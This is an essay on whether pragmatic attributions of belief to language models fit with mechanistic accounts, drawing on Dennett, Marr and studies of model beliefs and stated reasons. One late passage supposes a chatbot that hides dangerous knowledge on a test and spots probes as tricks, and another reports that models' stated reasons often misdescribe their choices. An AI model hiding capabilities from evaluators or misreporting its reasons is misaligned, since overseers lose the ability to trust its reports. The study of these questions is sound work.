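# Pragmatic and mechanistic accounts of mental states, and what activation patterns tied to content add for language models

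## The question and the terms it uses

People explain and predict one another's behaviour by attributing mental states. For example, they might say that someone went to the fridge because she wanted a drink and believed there was one inside. Many people now talk the same way about large language models, the programs at the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT. A *pragmatic account* justifies these attributions by their usefulness, chiefly for prediction, explanation and coordination. A *mechanistic account* explains what a system does by describing its parts, their activities and their organisation. When the system is a brain, the account is biophysical.

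Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of the Netherlands and it answers "Amsterdam". The user says the chatbot knows its capitals. An engineer says that a program turned the question into lists of numbers, multiplied them by large matrices and produced a likely next word. Can both be right? Suppose the engineer then finds a pattern in those numbers that appears whenever the text is about Amsterdam being the capital. Has she learned anything about what the chatbot knows that its answers hadn't already shown?

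Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) give a qualified yes to the first question in *Large Language Models*, a position paper for the language-technology conference EMNLP. In their view, the two accounts lie at different levels of explanation and need not conflict. A level is a choice of variables, such as beliefs and desires, or neurons and their firing. They add that the pragmatist can look for activation patterns that correlate with mental content. Van Dijk reprinted the paper as a chapter of his Leiden doctoral thesis, *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025), and left the argument essentially unchanged.

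### Attitudes and their content

Saying that the chatbot knows that Amsterdam is the Dutch capital implies that it believes this, since knowledge is at least true belief. Belief is the standard example of a *propositional attitude*. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and its German translation, "Schnee ist weiss", express the same proposition. An attitude is a stance someone takes towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P": a subject S, an attitude A, and a sentence P that expresses the proposition. The proposition is the attitude's *content*. In the user's remark, S is the chatbot, A is believing, and the content is that Amsterdam is the Dutch capital.

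The same content can go with different attitudes, and the difference shows in behaviour. A tourist who believes the museum is open walks up to the door, while one who only hopes it is open looks up the opening hours first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts attitudes by their direction of fit. A belief has to match the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas the world has to come to match a desire. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding an AI system from its internals requires knowing both the content and the attitude. Finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active doesn't settle whether the content is "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".However the content is identified, it doesn't settle whether the system has it as a goal, believes it, or only supposes it for the sake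 of an inference.

Philosophers disagree about whether inner structure matters to belief at all. Representationalists, who are probably in the majority according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that a believer typically has an inner representation with the same content as the belief, and that this representation has to play the right role in inference and action. Dispositionalists hold that belief consists in how someone acts and would act, and that inner structure matters only so far as it grounds those dispositions. So a representationalist will take the engineer's findings as direct evidence about the user's remark, while a dispositionalist will want to know what they imply about the chatbot's further behaviour.

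Whether a chatbot has conscious experience is a separate question from whether it has mental states. Some philosophers, including John Searle, tie the two together by requiring that a mental state be at least potentially conscious. Others, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, allow for mental states that never become conscious. On their view, one can ask what a system believes without first settling whether it feels anything.

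### From a question to a next word

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the mechanism the engineer has in mind. Given the prompt "The capital city of the Netherlands is", the program splits the text into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. At this stage, the vector for "capital" is the same whether the text is about cities or banking.

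The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, which add context. Transformers, the dominant design for language models, do this through attention. For every token, the layer computes a weighted combination of information from other tokens, with larger weights for those that matter more. The vector at the final "is" can therefore pick up information from "capital" and "Netherlands". Several attention heads do this in parallel, and a head may specialise, for example in matching verbs to their subjects.

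Layers also contain artificial neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result:

$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

The $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_{ji}$ are the weights on the connections into neuron $j$, and $f$ might, for example, replace negative sums with zero. The engineer's matrix multiplications compute all the sums in a layer at once by multiplying the vector of inputs by a matrix of weights. The output $a_j$ is an *activation*. The word also refers to the vectors passed between layers, and an *activation pattern* is a configuration of many such numbers.

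After the last layer the program converts the vector at the final position into a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t \mid \text{all preceding tokens}) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If there were only three candidates, with scores of 6 for "Amsterdam", 3 for "Rotterdam" and 1 for "located", their probabilities would be about 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

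Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error in predicting the next token of a huge body of text. After training, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations are new for every input. Chalmers relates this to the older distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A person asleep still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France, while a judgement she is making now is occurrent. In a network, he would look for dispositional attitudes in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. An engineer would then learn from an activation pattern mainly about the system's state during that particular exchange.

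The word "it" is also ambiguous when the user says that it knows something. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, separates the bare model, a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, from the chatbot built around it. The chatbot adds an inner loop that samples tokens until the reply is complete, and an outer loop that alternates between the user's turns and its own. Shanahan finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to the bare model, because it is passive, but increasingly natural to attribute them to a system as it gains access to images, the web or a robot's body. The user judges by the behaviour of the whole chatbot, while the activations are in the network inside it.

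The engineer's description contradicts the user only if it says that the model is *just* predicting the next word. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that a strict reductionist would say that language models merely crunch numbers and don't predict words either. They think "next-token predictor" is still a correct description, given what training optimises, and that anyone who accepts this step up from number crunching has reason to move up a little further. Millière and Buckner call the inference from the training objective to "all they do is predict tokens" the redescription fallacy. The inference overlooks the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Rejecting it removes a bad argument against the user but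 doesn't show that she is right.

### The argument of van Dijk and colleagues

Van Dijk and colleagues introduce the Amsterdam example as a reply to Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Shanahan argued that someone who prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. Van Dijk and colleagues take him to mean that nothing more is going on, and that we therefore shouldn't speak of the model's topographical knowledge.

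This is stronger than what Shanahan wrote. In his main example, Alice asks her friend Bob, and then a program called BOT, which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi, and Shanahan allows Alice to say casually that both of them knew. But he denies that "know" has the same sense in the two cases, because BOT doesn't share a world with its users and can't check its answers against it. In the later paper he also rejects the reductionist reading and says he was concerned with the appropriate use of words.

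A real disagreement remains about what happens inside a model. Shanahan held in 2022 that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth of the word sequences it predicts. Van Dijk and colleagues answer that models acquire features during training that nobody explicitly trained them to have. In their example, a model can parse the prompt so that "of the Netherlands" modifies "the capital city", and the vectors for "the Netherlands" and "Amsterdam" are likely to have some geometric relation that helps with the answer. They add that models don't necessarily represent the example this way, and that their point doesn't require a model to "really" understand anything. Their point also doesn't refute Shanahan's claim, since a geometric relation between two names could exist whether or not anything in the network is sensitive to truth.

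Their pragmatist position consists of five claims:

1. Critics say that language models only predict words, that they master the form of language and not its use, and that they can teach us nothing about how children learn to speak. All three complaints come down to a lack of "real" understanding, and the critics seldom say what that is. Often they lean on Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book.
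2. An attempt to spell out "real" understanding leads to mental states, and nobody has access to those in others, human or machine. Put a fluent Chinese speaker in the room instead, and an observer outside sees the same answers as before.
3. Attributing mental states has, above all, pragmatic value. It lets people ignore the underlying complexity, predict behaviour and reach their goals. If someone is running towards a bus stop, we attribute a desire to catch the bus and expect a wave at the driver. (The idea comes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of treating something as a rational agent in order to predict it.)
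4. As language models spread, people will attribute mental states to them more often, and there is no comprehensive theory of this practice yet.
5. Pragmatism can fully explain the practice, and also why a community with other aims, such as scientists, may find it less acceptable.

According to a footnote, the account isn't normative, meaning it isn't a claim that people *should* think of language models in this way. The user may make her remark if it is useful to her, and the engineer doesn't have to join in.

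The second claim looks weak for machines. The observer in the Chinese Room argument sees only the answers, as a chatbot's user does, but an engineer with access to the model can record every activation behind an answer. Van Dijk and colleagues could reply that these activations don't come with labels such as "belief", so the mental state still can't be observed. That may be right, but the rule-follower and the Chinese speaker then differ in something we can examine, so their identical answers no longer show that evidence about mental states is out of reach.

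Van Dijk and colleagues think scientists may well balk at saying that a model believes things, though not because it lacks "real" understanding. Scientists want a concept to help with prediction, but also to cohere with accepted theories, keep explanations simple and apply widely. Attributing mental states to language models may not fit well with accepted theories, because neuroscientists map mental states to patterns of neuronal activity, and artificial neurons are at best loosely analogous to biological ones. Some philosophers also regard mental states in machines as a category mistake, because they think such states are properties of beings like humans.

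The paper ends with a passage on mechanism. A pragmatic account of human mental states abstracts away from their biophysical correlates, but it gives no reason not to look for them. A biophysical account may have its own uses, such as better treatment for dysfunctional mental states. According to the paper, it "does not necessarily conflict" with a pragmatic account, because it explains at a different level. Pragmatists also have no objection in principle to finding out which activation patterns in a language model are "correlated with mental state content in LLM input and output".

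### When would they conflict, and whose mental state is it?

When van Dijk and colleagues write "does not necessarily conflict", they claim only that some useful attribution and some mechanistic account are compatible, and they offer no way of telling when the two aren't. The engineer might find that the same internal machinery produces the right answer when the question is asked in Dutch, when it is reversed ("Amsterdam is the capital of which country?") and when it is buried in a request for travel plans. Or the engineer might find that the answer depends on the exact wording of the prompt and fails under paraphrase. Either finding would be a mechanistic account of the same correct answer, "Amsterdam". But the dependence on wording would give the user reason to expect failures that she wouldn't expect from someone who knows the capital. One could call this a conflict between the levels,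 or one could say that a useful attribution is less useful than it seemed. Van Dijk and colleagues don't discuss this question, and their remarks about scientists make it harder to ignore. If an attribution has to cohere with what neuroscientists find, then facts about neurons can count against it, at least among scientists, even though those facts belong to another level.

The phrase "correlated with mental state content" is unclear in a different way, because it leaves open whose mental state is meant. Suppose the user writes, "My brother thinks the capital is The Hague. Is he right?", and the chatbot replies that the capital is Amsterdam. The input contains the content of the brother's belief. The output expresses a different content, which one might attribute to the chatbot. The user has mental states too, since she is unsure and wants to know the answer. The engineer could find activation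 patterns that correlate with any of these. A pattern that correlates with "The Hague is the capital" might show that the network keeps track of what the brother thinks, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the chatbot thinks so too.

Van Dijk and colleagues probably meant to include such cases, since they write "input" as well as "output" and suggest elsewhere in the paper that models can recover something about users' mental states from text. But even a pattern that correlates with Amsterdam's being the capital could appear when the model processes a sentence that denies this, or a quiz question that lists Amsterdam among the options. The user said that the chatbot itself knows the capital, and a correlation with content alone doesn't establish who holds an attitude toward that content or whether the attitude is knowledge.

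## How attributing mental states by their usefulness works

Van Dijk and colleagues build on the intentional stance, which goes back to Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). In that paper, Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs, desires, hopes or hunches to it.

### From assumed beliefs to a prediction

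Suppose someone asks an AI travel assistant to get her from Amsterdam to The Hague for a meeting at nine. To predict what it will do, she can follow the recipe that *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online introduction to the idea, quotes from Dennett:

1. She decides to treat the assistant as a rational agent, one that does whatever best serves its goals given what it believes.
2. She works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. It has her message and a timetable, so it ought to believe that the meeting starts at nine and that the 7:50 train arrives at 8:40.
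3. She works out which desires it ought to have in the same way. A travel assistant ought to want her to arrive on time.
4. She derives the action. The assistant will book the 7:50 or something earlier, and not the 8:20, which arrives ten minutes late. Then she checks what it books.

She assumes that the assistant believes what a sensible agent in its position would, and revises that assumption if it does something unexpected. If it books the 8:20, she might conclude that it thought the meeting started at half past nine, and she can test that by asking it to order a taxi from the station. She does all this without looking inside the assistant for its beliefs.

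Dennett contrasts this with two other ways of predicting. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they click on an icon without thinking about voltages.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, applies all three stances to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell is off. From the physical stance, one applies this rule cell by cell and never makes a mistake. Recurring shapes include the glider, a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and the eater, which destroys gliders and then repairs itself. Someone who knows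 these shapes can predict from the design stance that an eater will consume a glider within four ticks, although stray debris may interfere. With enough gliders and eaters, one could build a general-purpose computer that plays chess. An observer who recognises the chess program can take the intentional stance and predict White's next move by asking which is best. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but she can do in her head what would otherwise mean calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks.

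Attributing mental states simplifies prediction just as much for people. Nobody could trace the light from a thrown brick to a man's eye, and the signals from there to his muscles, to predict that he will duck, yet anyone can make that prediction.

Language models fit the scheme less neatly because the design stance is of limited use for predicting their behavior. An engineer can predict from a chatbot's design that it will stop after a maximum number of tokens. But training, not an engineer, set the weights that make it answer "Amsterdam" rather than "Rotterdam". To predict that answer, she can compute it from the weights or reason from what the chatbot knows, and she has few options between these two. Research on activations is partly an attempt to provide more.

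*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) describes the success of the intentional stance as a purely pragmatic matter, which one can settle without asking whether the object *really* has beliefs. On this view, some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can think. Dennett came to think that attributions of belief are more than a convenience, since we can also learn something about the world from their success.

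### When a pattern is real

His argument starts with a simpler case. A program prints frames of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars. The program then flips some of the dots at random, from black to white or white to black. The bars are obvious when it flips few dots and no longer visible when it flips half of them. He asks whether the bars are really there in the frames in between.

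Dennett's answer depends on how many bits it takes to transmit a frame exactly. One can always send the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits, or one can describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness and proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description.

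He doesn't calculate the savings, but information theory makes this easy. If each of $N$ dots has probability $p$ of being an exception, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about

$$N \cdot H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 10% noise, $H(0.1)$ is about 0.469, so the exceptions cost about 422 bits. The table compares this with a cruder method that gives the number of each exceptional dot, at ten bits per number.

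| Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits if one numbers every exception | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Describing the bars adds perhaps a few dozen bits to each total. The pattern therefore saves about half of the bit map at 10% noise, and still saves something at 25%. At 50%, the full description is slightly longer than the bit map. The cruder method shows why Dennett doesn't require anyone to have found the shorter description. Someone who numbered the exceptions would conclude that the bars save nothing at 10% noise, even though the bars are easy to see.

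For mental states, a person's actions correspond to the dots. A set of beliefs and desires, plus the assumption that she is roughly rational, corresponds to the bars, and the times she surprises us are the exceptions. An attribution can be wrong quite often and still describe a real pattern.

The pattern also has to hold when the physical details change. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts human affairs by physics alone. A human's prediction from beliefs and desires would look miraculous to this Martian, because it comes true through such a complicated series of physical events. Dennett replies that human affairs contain patterns that hold across variations in the physical details, and that we describe these patterns in terms of what rational agents believe, want and intend.

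### What usefulness justifies

Philosophers who agree that attributing mental states is useful still disagree about what this entitles us to say. Van Dijk and colleagues give the most permissive answer. Citing the pragmatist Richard Rorty, they say that mental-state concepts help a community reach its goals, and that the community needs no further justification for using them. These goals include prediction, but users also attribute mental states to make requests ("Do you know how to do this?"), explain errors and judge how far they can rely on an answer. For a Mars rover, they think physical models serve our goals better than mental-state concepts do. They don't advocate chatbots that imitate friends or dead relatives, but they accept that these could have pragmatic value by giving people a sense of relationship or some consolation.

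Consider a widow who talks to a chatbot that imitates her husband and says that it cares about her. If this comforts her, the comfort counts in favour of the attribution on their account. Dennett would not consider that enough. He reads Rorty as holding that the pattern exists only in the eye of the beholder, and asks how Rorty would then distinguish everyday psychology from astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, and their followers value them. But nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, whereas people successfully rely every day on predictions based on one another's beliefs and desires. If the widow's chatbot cares about her, it should, for example, notice when she stops eating and try to do something about it. If it does nothing like this, then on Dennett's account she is mistaken, even if she still finds the thought useful.

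Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity isn't a part that could be found by taking an object apart, but someone who is wrong about where it is will drop things. Van Dijk and colleagues draw on both Dennett and Rorty without discussing where they disagree. They conclude that attributing mental states to a system depends on the pragmatic value to us, not on whether the system actually has them, which seems closer to Rorty's view.

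A third view, mental fictionalism, treats the mind as a useful fiction. In *Mind as Metaphor*, Toon (2023) argues that we talk *as if* people had an inner world of beliefs and desires in order to say something about them and how they behave. He rejects the usual view that such talk describes inner machinery. Someone can likewise say that a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot without believing that Italy is a boot, and still be right or wrong about where the town is. The sentence "the chatbot thinks the museum is closed" could also convey something correct about how the chatbot will behave without being literally true.

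Fictionalism has its own problem, which philosophers call cognitive collapse. Treating something as a fiction apparently requires pretending or imagining that it is so. But pretending and imagining are mental states, so the theory seems to need what it says doesn't exist. *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, a reply to Toon, objects to his description of the inner world as a story we can't avoid telling. It cites historical and anthropological evidence that people talked about belief and desire long before they had a concept of the mind, and in many places without one. If that is right, we could drop the metaphor of an inner world and still attribute beliefs and desires.

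The choice between these views makes little practical difference as long as the predictions keep coming true. Van Dijk and colleagues would call an attribution mistaken when it stops being useful to the people who make it, whereas Dennett would call it mistaken when it stops yielding accurate predictions. Dennett's condition is easier to test on a language model.

### One degree of belief, sixteen answers

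*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case and interpreted as its degree of belief, predicts the model's other answers about the same case.

They use 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. In the third, the model reads the design of a social-science experiment, and the unknown is whether the average outcome will be higher in one condition than in the other.

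Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions to the model about every case, each in a separate prompt. Three ask how likely the event is, once as a number and twice as a choice between five options. The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these comes without further instructions, and the other 12 specify the stakes in one of three ways: a rule to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, a statement that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or a bet that wins four points if the patient is sick and loses one point if not. Someone who only cares about average winnings should accept the bet when $4p > 1-p$, which again means when $p$ is above 20%. So an agent with a coherent belief about the patient should respond to all three in the same way.

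For each yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1\mid z) = \alpha + \beta\cdot\text{logit}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, $a=1$ means that the model answers yes, and $\text{logit}(z)$ is $\log\frac{z}{1-z}$. The parameter $\beta$ must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. A larger $\beta$ makes the switch from no to yes more abrupt. The switch happens where $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha/\beta$, which is at a belief of 20% if $\beta$ is 3 and $\alpha$ is 4.16. With these values, the model would recommend screening about 8% of the time when its degree of belief is 10%, and about 83% of the time when it is 30%.

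These restrictions matter because a single number could encode any behaviour if the functions linking it to the answers were flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves, and two hidden numbers instead of one, but neither change improved the predictions noticeably.

They estimated the parameters on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, or did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance index and $R^2$. The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the prediction ranks correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and $R^2$ between 60 and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions still rose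 with the inferred belief, but weakly and noisily, whereas the strongest models came close to switching at a sharp threshold. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

The transfer tests are better evidence, since an attribution should also help with situations one hasn't seen before. Smolin and Wilder estimated the parameters on two of the three ways of stating the stakes and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with domains, and then with both at once. To do this they used one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ for all the decisions and built in the threshold $\tau$ that each prompt implies:

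$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1\mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)]$$

For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and $R^2$ stayed between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who had seen such a model make decisions only about werewolves and experiments could therefore infer its belief about a patient from some of its answers and predict how it would bet on that patient. The predictions got considerably worse for weaker models.

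One could object that the number $z$ only measures how the model reacts to the prompt. A profile of an elderly diabetic might raise all 16 answers in a system that only associates certain words with disease. But such associations alone would not explain why the capable models lower their threshold when missing a case becomes more serious. A dispositionalist could also reply that having a belief consists in reacting to the evidence this way across many kinds of decision. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, and a program that looked up stored answers could in principle produce the same fit. Their tests also cover only one-off decisions about a single unknown, which are a small part of what people use language models for.

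Smolin and Wilder found that they could easily measure the best models' beliefs by asking for them. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less consistent. They often required more confidence before acting if the prompt described the decision as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, but not as probabilities that they can report and then apply. They also think that such a behavioural measure is useful to researchers who look for beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, because it specifies what behaviour the activations should explain.

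### Does the belief belong to the model or to the conversation?

In a blog post about the psychology of language models, Wilder asks what holds the belief. It could be the trained model alone, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model plus the conversation so far. This is close to Shanahan's distinction between a bare model and the chatbot built around it. The answer affects what a user can expect when she opens a new chat.

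Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs belong entirely to the trained model. They had a model reason about each case five separate times without giving a number. From each of these texts they then generated five continuations, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases per domain, this gave 750 answers in each domain for each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Which text an answer followed accounted for about half of the variation among answers about the same case, but it shouldn't matter if beliefs belong entirely to the trained model. For example, one line of reasoning about a patient might lead to answers around 10%, and another about the same patient to answers around 25%.

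The figure leaves out the differences between cases, such as between a healthy patient and a sick one, and two conversations may agree closely on these. So it doesn't mean that half of what a model believes comes from the conversation. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder used the answers that followed one line of reasoning to predict the answers that followed another. These predictions were generally still better than chance, but worse than predictions from answers that followed the same line of reasoning. It seems reasonable to say that training gives the model views about kidney disease, and that a conversation leads it to a particular estimate for a particular patient.

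### Stated reasons and actual ones

The user may also want to know *why* the chatbot made a choice, but asking it works less well for this. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compare the reason a model gives with the reason that best explains its choices. They have models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option is better on every attribute. The model picks an option and names the attribute that mattered most.

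From the choices in 400 such problems, Freedman and Toni estimate how much weight the model gives to each attribute:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model chooses option A, $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A is better than B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose A is two levels better on efficacy, which has a weight of 1.5, and one level worse on safety, which has a weight of 2, and that nothing else makes a difference. Efficacy contributes 3 and safety −2, so the predicted probability of A is about 73%. Freedman and Toni would call efficacy the driver of this choice, even if the model's stated reason was safety.

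The test used 100 new problems about drugs, public policies and software, and four small models, each in a version that reasons at length and one that doesn't. The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the choices. Predicting the option that wins on more attributes was 17 percentage points less accurate, so the models weigh some attributes more heavily than others. But the attribute the models named was the one that drove the choice only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy.

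Some of the gap between 80.4% and 61.0% comes from how Freedman and Toni define the driver, which is the attribute that most favours the *predicted* choice. When the prediction is wrong, the model has chosen the other option and will normally name an attribute that favours that one, so its stated reason will rarely match the driver. Without these cases, agreement would be about 76% (61.0 divided by 80.4). More of the disagreement comes from cases where two attributes contributed almost equally to the option the model chose. In these cases, its stated reason differed from the driver 42% of the time, compared with 11% when one attribute was clearly ahead.

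The model still gives the wrong reason for some choices, if the estimated weights are right. Freedman and Toni checked this on 314 cases in which the stated reason and the weights disagreed, by removing one attribute from the description of both options. The model changed its choice 59% of the time when they removed the driver and 36% of the time when they removed the attribute it had named. So the weights are a better guide than the stated reasons to what the choice depends on. But the stated reasons aren't arbitrary. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute (the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border), the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

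They conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", local priorities that guide their choices and that they can only partly put into words. This doesn't contradict the finding that a capable model's stated probability is a good measure of its belief, because a model can reliably report how likely something is without being able to accurately explain its choices. Psychologists have found something similar in people. The models also differ in size, so stronger ones might be better at giving reasons too.

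### Rival attributions and odd ones

In these experiments, the researchers decide in advance which mental states to look for. An ordinary interpreter has to choose them, and more than one choice may fit. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute broadly the same beliefs and desires to Ella but differ on some points. Both do well when they bet on what she will do. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett thinks that even if she does, this doesn't prove Brown right, because both observers accepted from the start that they would lose some bets. Jones lost this one, and Brown lost others, perhaps on whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. If neither can improve his interpretation by studying his losses, Dennett says, both have found real patterns, and no deeper fact settles which interpretation describes her real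 beliefs.

The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted that rival interpretations can be equally good, but he compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett's claim goes further because he allows equally good interpretations to make different predictions, while the choice of temperature scale never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze.

Smolin and Wilder's equation contains a milder indeterminacy, of the kind that Davidson had in mind. For any number $c$,

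$$\alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(z) = (\alpha - \beta c) + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) + c]$$

If $c$ is positive, the right-hand side describes a model that makes exactly the same decisions but is more confident that each patient is sick and demands more confidence before it recommends screening. To rule this out, Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability a model states is, on average, its degree of belief. In support of this assumption, a strong model that is told to screen at 20% starts recommending screening when its stated probability is around 20%. Someone who thinks the model overstates its beliefs and acts on lower ones would have to add that it misapplies the instruction by exactly as much as it overstates. The behaviour doesn't refute this, but it requires a coincidence that the simpler attribution doesn't need.

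Wilder argues that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires. If the chatbot says that the Dutch capital is Rotterdam, it may believe so, or it may know better and want to tease the user, or it may think that she calls Amsterdam "Rotterdam". So he doesn't think predictability is enough for belief. One also needs a standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances, which the second step of Dennett's recipe supplies. Neither people nor language models fully meet such a standard. Wilder admits that this is frustrating, but he sees no way around it.

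Dennett's criterion for real patterns also helps rule out bizarre attributions. Someone could try to shorten the description of the dots by naming each frame and sending only the name, but names that cover every possible frame of 900 dots must be 900 bits long, so this saves nothing. Bizarre attributions have a similar problem. If the teasing chatbot gets the next ten capitals right, the interpreter has to add that it was only in the mood for teasing once. As she adds more exceptions, her account of its mind soon becomes as long as the list of its answers.

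This removes the worst candidates but can leave several short ones. Suppose a chatbot fails a test of dangerous knowledge. "It doesn't know" and "it knows and is hiding it" are both simple, and they predict the same answers on the test. An evaluator can look for situations in which they predict different answers, for instance by offering the chatbot a reason to reveal what it knows. If it then answers correctly, she has good grounds for the second attribution. If it fails again, it may be ignorant or it may have recognized the offer as a trick, so she still can't tell which attribution is right.

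## How a mental and a mechanistic explanation of one system can both hold

An evaluator who can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether it is ignorant or hiding something may want to look at its activations. These could help her only if mental and mechanistic explanations are related, so it matters what it means to say that they belong to different levels.

### Three levels and many realisers

The best-known account of levels of explanation comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982) he separated three questions about any device that processes information: what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what hardware. One of his examples was a cash register, which computes the sum of the prices. It might represent them as decimal digits and add column by column, carrying where necessary, whereas Roman numerals would need a different procedure. It might carry out the procedure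 with metal wheels or transistors.

Marr thought the three answers were only loosely connected, since many procedures compute the same sum and many kinds of hardware can run the same procedure. When we attribute beliefs and desires to a system, we mostly answer his question about what it computes, because we describe what a sensible agent in its position would conclude and do. A list of activations describes something close to the hardware. Researchers who look for algorithms in a network are studying the procedure.

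Philosophers call this looseness *multiple realisation*. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that an octopus can presumably be in pain although its brain is very different from ours, so pain can't be identical with one type of human brain state. Octopuses and humans have different *realisers* of pain, which are lower-level states that play the same role. Similarly, two language models trained from different random starting weights will have different activations, but both may know that Amsterdam is the Dutch capital. If they do, no list of activations from one model could define what it is to know this.

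Descriptions at different levels can contradict each other through what they predict. "The register is adding the prices" and "the second wheel has turned by a tenth of a revolution" have no terms in common, so neither is the negation of the other, but both have consequences for the number in the display. Suppose a worn tooth prevents the register from carrying. A mechanic who has seen the tooth expects 9 plus 1 to come out as 0, while a shopkeeper who thinks the register adds expects 10. They can't both be right. Van Dijk and colleagues say that explanations at different levels need not conflict, but this is true only as long as the explanations agree wherever both make a prediction.

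### Does a psychological explanation need its mechanism?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that mechanisms can contain further mechanisms, so a mechanistic account can itself have several levels. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but the opening and closing of ion channels explains the firing. This is relevant to the possible objection that only the mechanistic account really explains anything, even if the mental account makes the same predictions.

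Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that psychologists' functional analyses are incomplete sketches of mechanisms. A functional analysis breaks a capacity down into simpler ones. For example, a psychologist might explain how people remember a phone number by saying that they store the digits and silently repeat them. Piccinini and Craver think this explanation has gaps because it leaves out which parts of the brain do the storing and repeating. Filling the gaps would turn it into a mechanistic explanation. They also think that function and structure constrain each other. If no part of the brain could carry out one of the proposed steps, the analysis is wrong, however well it fits people's behavior.

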